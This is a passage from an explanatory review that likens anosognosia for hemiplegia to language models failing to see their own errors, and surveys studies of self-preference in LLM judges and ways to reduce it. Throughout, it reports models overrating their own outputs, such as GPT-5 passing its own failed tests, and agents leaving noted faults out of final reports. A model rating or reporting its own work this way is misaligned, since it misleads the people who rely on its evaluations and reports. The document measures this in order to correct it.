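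According to *Multiple Network Disconnection in Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, some patients attribute their failure to move to a fall, to arthritis or to not wanting to move just then, while others claim to have moved. *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes*, a 2025 review, reports that about a third of patients make this claim about movements of one limb, and half make it about movements of both limbs.

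Patients' behaviour can also contradict what they say. *Motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* (Jenkinson and Fotopoulou) describes patients who deny that they are paralysed but stay in bed, and others who admit it but try to walk. A patient may also be unaware of a paralysed arm while acknowledging a paralysed leg.

### An expected movement and a motionless hand

Many accounts of anosognosia start from a model of movement control. When a person decides to lift an arm, the brain issues a motor command and uses a copy of it to predict what the movement will feel like. A mechanism called the comparator checks this prediction against signals from the limb. If they don't match, an error signal can correct the person's awareness. Healthy people often fail to notice small errors in their own movements, which suggests that the feeling of having moved depends mainly on the prediction.

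Jenkinson and Fotopoulou compare three ways this process could break down. Heilman and colleagues proposed that patients form no intention to move, so they predict nothing and the arm's stillness causes no mismatch. Frith and colleagues proposed that patients do form the intention, but too little feedback arrives to contradict it. Berti and colleagues instead attribute the failure to damage in the comparator. Heilman's proposal does not easily explain why some patients feel a movement that never happened.

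Fotopoulou, Tsakiris and colleagues (2008), in *The role of motor intention in motor awareness*, tested whether intention produces that feeling. They studied four paralysed patients with anosognosia and four without. Each patient saw a realistic rubber hand in place of their paralysed left hand and took it for their own. In the critical condition, the experimenter asked the patient to move their left hand, but the rubber hand stayed still. In other conditions, the patient expected the experimenter to move the hand, or expected no movement. The patient then answered, "Did your left hand move?"

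Patients with anosognosia were more likely than the controls to claim that the motionless hand had moved when they had intended to move it. The controls did not claim any movement when the hand was still. When the patients expected someone else to move the hand, they could report that it had stayed still. Failure to see the hand cannot explain this difference, because it was in the same place throughout, and neither can a general inability to notice unexpected events.

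The experiment is small, and its reported P value is puzzling. The reported U statistic of 16 is the largest possible for two groups of four, which would mean that every patient with anosognosia scored above every control. That pattern is clear, but splitting eight people into two groups of four at random would produce it about once in 70 tries. The reported P < 0.001 is therefore hard to reconcile with a comparison of eight patients.

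A study that Jenkinson and Fotopoulou review also suggests that patients with anosognosia can still plan movements. Eight of these patients said how they would grasp a handle with their paralysed hand. Their answers matched the appropriate grip about 80% of the time, as did those of ten paralysed patients without anosognosia.

### How a belief can survive contrary evidence

Bayes' rule shows how a strong expectation can outweigh the evidence:

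odds after the evidence = odds before it × (probability of the evidence if the arm moved / probability of the evidence if it stayed still)

Suppose a patient's prior odds are 99 to 1 that the arm moved, and the patient then sees something 20 times as likely if the arm stayed still. The odds fall to 99/20, or 4.95 to 1, so the patient is still about 83% sure that the arm moved. Evidence 1,000 times as likely if the arm stayed still would lower the odds to 0.099 to 1, or about 9%.

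The patient can also reach the same false belief by giving strong evidence too little weight. If the patient gives evidence of 1,000 to 1 a weight w, it counts as 1,000^w to 1. With a weight of 0.43 instead of 1, it counts as only about 20 to 1, and the patient is again about 83% sure. Computational accounts describe this weight in terms of precision, which is how reliable the brain takes a signal to be.

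A strong prior alone does not easily explain why the belief lasts. If we apply the same figures to the belief that the arm *can* move, and treat each failed attempt as independent evidence of 20 to 1 against it, one failure leaves the belief at 83%, a second reduces it to 20% and a third to about 1%. Patients fail far more often than that, so something must keep the failures from accumulating as evidence. Patients may give each failure too little weight, or explain it away as an exception.

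### Patients who notice a failure but keep the belief

Kirsch, Mathys and colleagues studied this problem in *Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now* (2021). They tested 26 patients with paralysis after a right-sided stroke, 11 with anosognosia and 15 without. The patients rated from 0 to 10 how well they could do an everyday task that takes two hands, such as putting on gloves. They then tried the task for up to a minute, rated how well they had done, and rated again how well they could do it. Each patient did one task with the objects on the left and another with them on the right.

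Before trying, patients with anosognosia overestimated their ability far more than the others did. After trying, most of them recognised that they had failed, whichever side the objects were on. Surprisingly, when they rated their ability again, they went back towards their original belief for objects on the left, giving significantly higher ratings than they had given the failed attempt. Their ratings for objects on the right did not change significantly. One patient was still sure of being able to put on gloves, adding, "I just could not do it now", and expected no difficulty at home.

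To model the final rating, Kirsch and colleagues used a Bayesian formula:

new rating = first rating + w × (rating of the attempt − first rating)

If a patient first gives a rating of 8 and then rates the failed attempt at 2, the model predicts a new rating of 5 when the second rating has a weight of 0.5, and 6.5 when it has a weight of 0.25. One version of the model based the weight on the patient's confidence in each rating. The other based it on neglect, a disorder of attention to one side of space that often accompanies anosognosia. The neglect version came closer to the patients' ratings on the left.

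This weakly supports the idea that patients underuse the evidence. The model sets the weight w to 1/(1 + score), where the neglect score runs from 0 to 100, so a score of 3 reduces w to 0.25. The model therefore predicts that nearly every patient with noticeable neglect will return to the first rating. It also uses the same neglect score for both sides, so it cannot explain why the patients relapsed more on the left. Kirsch and colleagues acknowledge the small number of patients and trials.

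The results seem to conflict with the rubber-hand experiment, in which patients claimed a movement that had not happened. The difference may be that a minute of failing to put on gloves is harder to overlook than a brief view of a still hand, much as evidence of 1,000 to 1 can overcome a prior that evidence of 20 to 1 cannot. But the gloves experiment also shows that noticing one failure may not correct the general belief.

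### Damage, disconnection and denial

Anatomical evidence also supports the theory of a damaged comparator. Berti, Pia and colleagues (2005), in *Shared Cortical Anatomy for Motor Awareness and Motor Control*, compared the brain damage of paralysed patients and found that denial of paralysis was associated with lesions in areas that plan movements, as well as in the motor and somatosensory cortex. They suggest that the network responsible for a function may also monitor it. A single lesion could then remove both the ability to move and the ability to notice the loss.

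Pacella and colleagues doubt that a fault in monitoring movement is enough to explain anosognosia. They analysed brain scans of 174 patients, 95 with anosognosia and 79 without, and estimated which connections each lesion had cut. Anosognosia was associated with damage to three systems: one for movement, one for emotion and memory, and one for attention to what matters. Damage to any one system could not fully explain the condition, and the statistical model that predicted it best combined the cut connections with direct damage to brain tissue.

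Pacella and colleagues conclude that patients have trouble both monitoring movement and updating beliefs about themselves. This fits the relapse that Kirsch and colleagues found, and would explain why patients can remain in denial after so many failures. But the location of a lesion cannot show how the brain combines expectations with evidence, so the finding is compatible with several accounts of that process.

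Lost sensation can also contribute to anosognosia. *The ABCs of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, a summary of a clinical study, reports that loss of the sense of limb position was the most important factor in the earliest phase after a stroke, and that neglect and disorientation mattered more later.

An older theory treats anosognosia as psychological denial. *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia* describes how Weinstein and Kahn asked relatives and close associates about patients' personalities before the illness. Patients with anosognosia had more often coped with problems by denying them. However, the relatives already knew how the patients were behaving, which could have influenced their memories. *The ABCs of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* reports no association between anosognosia and personality or emotional traits.

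The rubber-hand experiment does not rule out that motivation contributes to the false belief. Seeing the hand stay still is distressing only if the patient has tried to move it, so a wish to avoid distress could also produce an effect specific to intended movements. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou describe a patient who suddenly and permanently regained awareness after watching a video of herself. Her mood worsened, and she later explained that she had kept hoping she could move. This single case suggests that emotion may help maintain the false belief, but it cannot show that emotion causes it.

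### What corresponds to the prior and the evidence?

The Bayesian account best fits a model checking its own answer. The table matches the account's terms to quantities that researchers can measure in a language model.

| Term | In the patient | In the model | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | Expectation that the arm moved | Credence in the answer before the check | How often the model gives that answer in repeated samples |
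| Evidence | Sight and feel of the still arm | What the check finds | How much more often the check rejects wrong answers than right ones |
| Weight | How much the failure counts | How much the finding changes the verdict | Change in confidence compared with Bayes' rule |
| Final belief | Belief that the arm moved | Belief that the answer is right | Probability of a favourable verdict |

Suppose a check rejects 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. A rejection is then six times as likely if the answer is wrong as if it is right. If the prior odds are 99 to 1 that the answer is right, a model that correctly combines those odds with the rejection will still assign a 94% probability to the answer being right. If the check rejects only 20% of wrong answers and still rejects 10% of right ones, a rejection is only twice as likely for a wrong answer.

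Repeated samples measure the prior imperfectly, because a model can produce an answer often without judging it likely to be correct. Perplexity is a worse measure, because it depends on the wording as well as the claim. If a judge prefers familiar wording when quality is equal, that preference has no counterpart in the patient's calculation.

A model that rereads its answer may simply repeat the calculation that produced it. The second judgment then adds no new evidence, so under Bayes' rule the odds should stay at 99 to 1. The patient's motionless arm, by contrast, provides information that the intention to move did not contain. The nearest equivalent for a model is an outside result, such as a failed software test, although checking the answer in a different way can also help.

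Researchers have measured how much weight a few models give to advice against their answers, and the results partly contradict the comparison. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026), a philosophical paper on self-correction, discusses experiments in which Kumaran and colleagues gave models such advice. Above a certain level of confidence, the models abruptly began to resist it. But they also gave contrary advice more weight than Bayes' rule prescribes, whereas a patient with anosognosia can keep denying the impairment despite repeated failures and what doctors say.

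### When the same evidence counts differently

The closest resemblance is that in both cases a judgment can depend on who performed the action, even when the evidence about success stays the same. The patients in the rubber-hand experiment misjudged a still hand mainly when they had intended to move it. In the experiments by Khullar and colleagues, presenting a patch in the assistant turn raised models' ratings of it mainly when they had written it.

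An outside perspective can help in both cases. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou describe patients who denied their own difficulty in walking but recognised it when asked how well the examiner would walk in the same condition. GPT-5 likewise judged its own patches more accurately when they were in a user turn. However, these are similarities in behaviour. The model experiments did not establish that a strong expectation caused the errors, and the patients' improvement has several possible explanations.

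### Information that does not reach self-report

Some patients who deny their paralysis seem to have information about it. In *Implicit awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, Fotopoulou, Pernigo and colleagues (2010) tested 14 paralysed patients, seven of whom had anosognosia. The patients completed sentences with unrelated words, which meant suppressing the obvious ending. Compared with the aware patients, those with anosognosia slowed down more on sentences about paralysis than on sentences about other unpleasant themes. Yet they denied that the sentences about paralysis applied to them. Six of the seven showed this pattern individually.

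Agolli distinguishes three ways a system can have information, which helps to compare this result with findings about models. The system may *contain* information that an outsider could recover from its internal states. It may also *use* the information, so that it affects what the system does. Finally, the information may be *available to self-assessment*, so that it affects the system's judgment of its own reasoning. The slower responses suggest that the patients used information about their paralysis that did not affect their explicit answers.

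Models can contain information about their mistakes that their self-assessments don't fully reflect. Agolli cites a study by Orgad and colleagues in which a classifier used a model's activations at the words of its answer to predict whether the answer was right. On one set of questions, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.74 when the model judged whether its own answer was true. This is the nearest counterpart to implicit awareness, because it concerns the model's own errors. But the classifier had been trained for the task and transferred poorly to other sets of questions, and its success does not show that the model used the information.

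Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026), in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, apply the clinical term to a different kind of self-knowledge. They tested whether four models could report their own quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory and can make its output worse. The models could not reliably report whether they were running at 16, 8 or 4 bits. Some 4-bit models reported quantization more often, but the results varied widely with the quantization method.

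A classifier could identify the number of bits from the models' activations almost perfectly after the first quantized layer. It was right just under 40% of the time when given generated text, compared with 33% by chance. This explains why showing the models their own text did not help, unlike the video that restored one patient's awareness.

Izawa and colleagues then trained a small add-on to report the number of bits. It learned to recognise particular traces rather than quantization in general. It was always right for the quantization method used in training but failed on others, where it labelled 8-bit models as 16-bit.

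The comparison with anosognosia fits this experiment only loosely. A paralysed arm is an obvious impairment, whereas 8-bit quantization left almost no trace in the text, so there was little for the models to notice. The models were also not asked to find errors in their answers. Izawa and colleagues add that patients have lost a monitoring ability that once worked, while models probably never developed one.

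In a study of reports written by groups of agents, the agents put information into words, but it did not reach the final verdict. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (Fukui, 2026) tested whether ten models could find contradictions between distant sections of a document. When one agent read everything, nine of the models found most of the contradictions. When five agents each reviewed different sections, the combined reports from those nine models missed 74% to 100% of them.

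In one run, agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 wrote in their private records that the terms of a contract consistently favoured one side, but none of the contract's four contradictions appeared in the final report. Fukui interprets the records as showing that the agents had found the underlying fault. But a contract can be one-sided without contradicting itself, so the agents may not have identified the specific errors. The document was also someone else's, so this was a failure of reporting more than a lack of awareness of one's own mistake.

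### When self-criticism is wrong

Agolli is mainly concerned with systems that judge their own reasoning too harshly, which is the opposite of anosognosia. An agent is epistemically akratic if it believes a conclusion while also believing that its evidence does not justify that conclusion. Agolli argues that the natural remedy, making the agent drop any conclusion that its self-assessment rejects, can make the agent worse even if its self-assessment is usually right.

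In an invented example, a reliable evaluator has warned an agent about 1,000 of its conclusions. The reasoning was unsound in 900 cases and sound in 100. The agent earns one point for keeping a conclusion with sound reasoning, loses one for keeping a conclusion with unsound reasoning, and scores zero for dropping either. It therefore scores 0 if it obeys every warning and −800 if it ignores them all.

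Suppose the agent has an internal signal that is present in 95 of the sound cases and 45 of the unsound ones. If it keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present, it scores 95 − 45, or 50. Its self-assessment has no access to this signal and relies on a different clue. The self-assessment is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases, but it rejects 101 of the 140 conclusions that the agent keeps, including 57 sound ones. If the agent also dropped every conclusion that its self-assessment rejects, its score would fall from 50 to 37.

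The self-assessment does badly here because its veto matters only when it conflicts with the rest of the agent, and the self-assessment's errors are concentrated in those cases. Agolli suggests treating the conflict as a reason to check a conclusion instead of automatically dropping it. The example shows that such an agent is possible, but Agolli acknowledges that no study has shown that a current system works this way.

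A simple comparison with anosognosia is incomplete because a conflict between a system's self-report and its internal states does not show which one is right. A doctor can examine a paralysed patient's limb, but with a model we need an independent check of the answer before we can call its favourable self-assessment a failure of awareness.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Patients with anosognosia have brain damage, and many have also lost sensation or attention to one side. A model checking an answer has no lesion and can read every token of the text. It may fail because training never taught it the habit of correcting mistakes. Tsui found that small changes in a prompt and training on examples with more corrections both made models fix mistakes they had previously left alone.

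Another difference is that a patient's false belief is about an ability, whereas perplexity describes a particular text. Asking a model to check its answer is most like asking a patient "How well have you done it?", which most of the anosognosic patients in the gloves experiment could answer fairly realistically. They made mistakes when they predicted what they would be able to do next. A model would make the equivalent mistake if it recognised a failure but then overestimated its ability to solve future problems. Studies of self-preference do not test this.

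Judges still reject many of their own mistakes, so self-preference is only partial. Anosognosia also varies in degree, so this alone does not rule out the comparison. A more serious problem is that much of the judges' failure in the matched-error comparisons came from a general inability to recognise the right answer, whereas patients with anosognosia fail to apply what they know about paralysis to their own bodies.

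The comparison is most useful for a narrower set of cases, where a model can recognise a mistake in a user turn but misses the same mistake in its own turn. In these cases, as in the rubber-hand experiment, the failure depends on the relation between the judge and the action. It is still unknown whether the text's familiarity plays the same role as the patient's expectation.

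## What does self-preference do to rankings and training, and what reduces it?

Self-preference matters in practice if it changes which model ranks higher or what a model learns in training. Studies of rubric grading give some of the clearest measurements of its effect on scores.

### Rubrics with checkable criteria

Pombal and colleagues tested whether judges favor their own output even when a criterion is as definite as "this program passes this test", which should leave little room for bias. They had 12 models mark their own and each other's output. As before, a ratio above 1 means a judge wrongly passed its own failures more often than those of unrelated models.

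GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of the 337 tests that its own programs failed, or 38%. For unrelated models' programs, it wrongly passed an average of 1.9% of failed tests, so the ratio was about 20. The ratio was 6.0 for GPT-oss-120B, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.83 for Qwen 3 235B. Definite criteria therefore do not prevent self-preference. On the instruction-following test IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but none exceeded 1.5 and most were compatible with no bias. Pairwise comparison of the same outputs produced much stronger self-preference than rubrics did.

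GPT-5 writes strong code, so its mistakes may be harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues therefore also calculated the ratio using only the tests that both GPT-5 and one other strong model had failed. The ratio fell to 7.1 against GPT-oss-120B, 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B. This is close to a matched-error control, although two programs can fail the same test for different reasons. GPT-5 may also misread a problem the same way when writing and judging. The confidence intervals for the main ratios are probably too narrow, because their calculation assumes that the roughly 32 tests of each program are independent.

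Length mattered most for programs. Across all judges, the ratio was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own programs and 5.32 for the longest, while on medical answers it rose only from 0.96 to 1.10. Longer programs are harder to check, so the increase on programs could reflect difficulty as well as favouritism. The ratio was also higher for medical answers that judges claimed as their own (1.01) than for those they did not (0.78), though the link with self-recognition was less clear than on programs. Differences in perplexity did not explain the bias on programs.

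### How far scores and ranks move

On the medical benchmark HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five large judges from different model families as the reference. After they corrected for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6 points out of 100 and Gemma 3 4B by 10.9. Five of the 12 judges underrated themselves, by up to 2.1 points.

Adding these errors to the panel's scores shows how they would affect the ranking. The panel put GPT-5 first with 71.2 points, about 8 ahead of the next model. GPT-5's own marks would widen that lead to about 14 points. Gemma 3 4B would rise from tenth place to fifth, almost level with GPT-5.

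Gemma's rise is partly due to poor judging. A judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones gives them similar scores, which helps weak models and hurts strong ones, and Gemma underrated GPT-5 by 12.5 points. But it overrated the two Llama models, which the panel ranked last, by less than 2 points, and its own two larger relatives by 8.5 and 5.8 points, so family preference probably contributed too.

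Judges were also more likely to overrate their own answers on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on untagged criteria. For communication, the extra odds of a judge overrating its own answer were 6.5 times as high, but this estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 1.1 to 38. Criteria that describe a fault raised those odds by only about 8%.

### Judges of image captions

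The same bias appears in models that judge text about images. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write captions for 4,500 images and score all 54,000 captions. Each judge scored every caption twice, once with human captions as a reference and once without, giving about 1.3 million scores.

They rescaled the ratings so that every judge had the same average and spread, then compared the ratings that different judges gave each model's captions. A model's self-preference score is the number of standard deviations by which its rating of its own captions exceeds the average judge's rating of them. The score was above zero for all 12 models, both with and without reference captions. With references, it ranged from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 3.02 for InternVL2.5-8B.

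With 12 judges, the highest possible score is about 3.3, so InternVL was nearly the only judge to rate its own captions so highly. The score does not show how large the bias was in points, because if the other 11 judges agreed almost exactly, even a tiny excess would put the twelfth near the maximum.

In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro described a pile of wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who was not in the picture. As judge, it gave this caption a perfect score, while most other judges gave it a lower score than they usually give. Gemini may have misread the picture again when judging, so the perfect score could come from a repeated mistake as well as from a preference for its own text. Koyama and colleagues did not test whether Gemini would have accepted another model's caption with the same mistake.

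### Students trained on a judge's text

A judge can also favour a model that learned from the judge's own writing. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained copies of two base models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The same three models that wrote the answers then judged the trained models against each other.

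The leakage score compares the win rate a student gets from its own teacher with its average win rate across both teachers in the pair. Suppose each teacher gives its own student a win rate of 60% and the other teacher gives that student 40%. The average is 50%, and 60% is a fifth higher, so the leakage score is 20%. Both teachers judge the same answers, so a difference in the students' quality cannot produce the score.

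For the pair GPT-4o and Gemini, the score averaged 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. For Llama and Gemini, it averaged 16.4% and 21.9%, and for GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero. All the large scores involve Gemini, whose judgments may simply differ more from those of the other two models. The score does not measure which model's judgments are better.

The next table gives the average scores for Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, or of models related to them.

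| Who wrote the student's training text | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's text | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A model from the judge's family, same series | 8.9% |
| A model from the judge's family, different series | 2.8% |

The teacher models could not reliably identify their own students' answers. From pairs of answers, GPT-4o picked its student's 52.0% of the time, Gemini 44.2% and Llama 29.8%, where chance is 50%. Yet a small classifier could tell the three students apart with 82.4% accuracy, so the teachers had left traces in their students' writing. Rewriting the answers to remove differences in style cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Evidently, a judge can favour text that resembles its own without being able to identify the source.

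The score also fell from 23.6% when the student imitated its teacher to 5.2% when the teacher supplied only preferences between pairs of answers. Training on preferences is closer to using a judge's verdicts as a training signal, and it passed on much less of the judge's taste.

### Bias over repeated rounds

An older concern is self-refinement, in which a model criticises its answer and rewrites it over several rounds. Xu and others reported in *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) that self-refinement amplifies a model's bias towards its own output. This could happen even as the answer improves. If each rewrite raised the model's own score by 0.5 points but the true quality by only 0.2, the model would overrate its answer by 1.5 points more after five rounds than at the start.

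Pombal and colleagues warn of a similar loop in reinforcement learning but did not train a model to test it. Their evidence is about scores, so it does not show how quickly such a loop would go wrong.

### Judges from other families

The simplest remedy is to keep a model from judging itself or other models in its family. This removes direct self-preference and the family effect, which averaged 6.7 percentage points in one controlled comparison, but it may also exclude the most accurate judge. It does not remove bias between models from different companies. For example, Koyama and colleagues found a strong mutual preference between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, but could not determine the cause because companies do not disclose all their training data.

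A mixed panel gives the related judge only one vote among several. Verga and others proposed this in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), and Pombal and colleagues tested it with five judges from different families. On programs, the majority vote cut the ratio for GPT-5's failures from 20.2 to 4.2, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 1.8 to 1.3. On IFEval, any reduction could have been due to chance. The panel was at least as accurate as its members in nearly every case, but it requires five verdicts instead of one.

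Self-preference does not explain all of the remaining 4.2. The panel passed a failure only if at least three of its five judges did, and at least two of those three came from outside GPT-5's family. So GPT-5's mistakes must also have misled judges from other families, as one would expect if the mistakes were hard to spot.

Pombal and colleagues conclude that a panel works best when its members are accurate, but their analysis does not support this well. It predicts the members' average self-preference when each judges alone, not the self-preference of the panel, and that average was higher in panels with more accurate members.

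For image captions, Koyama and colleagues combined five judges, with weights fitted to about 26,000 human ratings. On a bias scale where zero is the average judge, the combined judge scored 0.34 for InternVL's captions, compared with 3.03 for InternVL itself. For LLaVA-OneVision's captions, the score fell from 1.83 to −0.90, so the correction overshot. The combined judge agreed with human raters slightly more than GPT-4o did on one dataset (56.4 against 56.1) and less on another (59.0 against 61.5). Part of the reduction in bias is automatic, because mixing several judges brings the result closer to their average.

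### How much a larger panel adds

A panel of judges dilutes self-preference because its members favour different models. In an equally weighted average of five judges, GPT-5's 4.6-point bonus for itself adds only 0.9 points to the result. Averaging does not reduce errors that the judges share.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of about 1,000 items, when less than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. The correlation between errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

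Even adding judges from new families helps only up to a point. If the errors of every pair of judges have a correlation of 0.34, the effective number of judges cannot exceed 1/0.34, or about 2.9, however many join the panel. Hossain and colleagues also found that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate shared errors. They warn that counting every vote as independent evidence can make a difference between two models look statistically significant when it is not.

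### Bringing judges into agreement

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UDA*, tried to correct individual judges by moving their ratings towards the average of all judges. Each judge compares answers in pairs, and each verdict changes the Elo ratings of the two models:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how much one comparison affects the ratings. If two models have equal ratings, the expected result is 0.5, so with K at 32 a win adds 16 points. UDA uses a small neural network to choose K and soften the result for each comparison. If the network sets K to 8 and the result to 0.7, the same win adds only 1.6 points. The network's inputs include how closely each answer resembles the one the judge would write.

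The network learned from 450,000 verdicts by ten models on each other's answers, with no human labels. On 100 new prompts, it reduced the spread between judges' ratings by 63.4% and raised their average correlation with human ratings from 0.65 to 0.81. Judges had rated themselves from 21% below to 56% above the other judges' average, and the network narrowed this range to between 15% below and 4% above.

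However, the plain average of all ten judges correlated at 0.89 with the human ratings, better than the corrected judges did. UDA is therefore most useful to someone who can run all ten judges once, for training, but not for every later test. UDA also requires the judge to write its own answer to each prompt. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may make good judges worse and would reinforce any bias most judges share.

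One of their experiments shows why agreement is a poor measure of success. When they removed the inputs based on the judge's own answer, the judges agreed more (the spread fell slightly further, by 66.2%) but were less accurate (the correlation with human ratings dropped to 0.51). The human ratings provide an outside check on accuracy, but Zhang and colleagues did not test whether a judge treated its own mistakes differently from other models' mistakes.

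### Breaking a verdict into parts

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) changes only the prompt. The judge chooses the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer chosen on at least three of the five wins. The idea is that a familiar style will have less influence on five narrow questions than on one general verdict.

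To measure the bias, they used pairs of answers that two other models, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had scored within 0.25 points of each other on a ten-point scale:

bias = P(judge picks its own answer in both orders) − P(judge picks a given third-party answer in both orders)

The second probability comes from pairs that do not include the judge's own answer. Among 20 judges, the bias ranged from +0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and nine judges clearly favoured other models.

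The subtraction cannot remove general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, though Yang and colleagues intend it to. The baseline includes each pair twice, with each answer in turn as the "given" one. A judge that always prefers the longer answer therefore picks the given answer half the time, as it would if it had no taste for length. The baseline depends only on how often the judge is consistent across the two orders. A judge that writes long answers and prefers them whoever wrote them will still appear to favour its own.

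The two answers in a pair may not be equal in quality either. The two scoring models' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the gap allowed within a pair. When human experts checked difficult cases, they agreed with the classification of pairs as equal or unequal 79.8% of the time.

The five-part prompt reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased judges, and Yang and colleagues report that the judges could still identify clearly better answers. Most of the reduction came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 69.9%. The reductions for the other three must have averaged only about 10% to 19%, depending on how the overall average was calculated. The method needs no training, but each verdict takes more computation because the judge has to answer more questions.

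### Steering the judge's activations

In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the bias by adding a fixed vector to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as it compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's. They found one version of the vector by subtracting average activations on biased votes from those on unbiased votes, and another by searching for the vector that best reversed biased votes. A panel of three other models supplied the reference judgment.

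The table shows how often each method changed the judge's vote. An ideal method would change every biased vote and no others. For comparison, Barzdukas and colleagues also trained the judge on the panel's verdicts with direct preference optimisation.

| Method | Biased votes | Justified votes for itself | Justified votes for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
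| Averages, authors shown | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Search, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Search, authors shown | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Preference training | 49% | 11% | 8% |

The 97% is much less impressive beside the other columns. The directions based on averages reversed nearly all votes for the judge's own summary, justified or not, so they mostly made the judge vote for the other summary. If the three kinds of vote were equally common, preference training would correct 49 votes in every 300 and spoil 19, while the best steering method would correct 97 and spoil 97. Preference training may have had an advantage, though, if the test included examples the judge had trained on. A prompt that warned the judge about the bias changed none of the biased votes.

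The gold judgment is also weak on the votes that matter most, those classed as biased. Human checkers agreed with the panel on only 43.8% of these, compared with 80.2% of all votes. If the human checkers are right, reversing every "biased" vote would create more errors than it removed. Steering also requires access to the model's activations, which companies usually don't give to users of closed models.

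### Reasoning before the verdict

Having a judge reason before it decides is easy to try, but studies conflict on whether it reduces self-preference. In one study, judges that reasoned first voted for their own wrong answers much less often. With the matched-error control, reasoning had an inconsistent effect on the part of the bias specific to the judge's own text. Yang and colleagues found that reasoning sometimes slightly increased the bias.

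Li and colleagues tested several ways to reduce GPT-4's preference for models trained on text from GPT-4 or related models. They used human votes to identify GPT-4's errors, then subtracted the rate of errors against these models from the rate of errors in their favour. Reasoning reduced the difference from 17.8 to 15.6. Paraphrasing the answers and adding a warning to the prompt did not help. Adjusting the verdicts with a bias estimate from a separate set of examples worked best, reducing the difference to 7.3, but it requires extra labelled data. The subtraction cancels errors that are equally common in both directions, but not errors that arise because one model's mistakes are harder to spot.

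In tests by Pombal and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy at judging instruction-following rose from 84% at the default reasoning setting to 92% at high effort, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from 0.98 to 1.63. GPT-5's ratio was 1.71 at low effort and 1.60 at high effort, a difference well within the margin of error.

Both changes in Claude's results can happen together because the ratio also depends on how the judge treats other models. For example, a judge might wrongly pass 36% of its own failures and 37% of other models' failures without reasoning, but 16% of its own and 10% of the others' with reasoning. It then makes far fewer mistakes overall, but its ratio rises from about 1 to 1.6, which makes its comparisons between its own model and a rival less fair.
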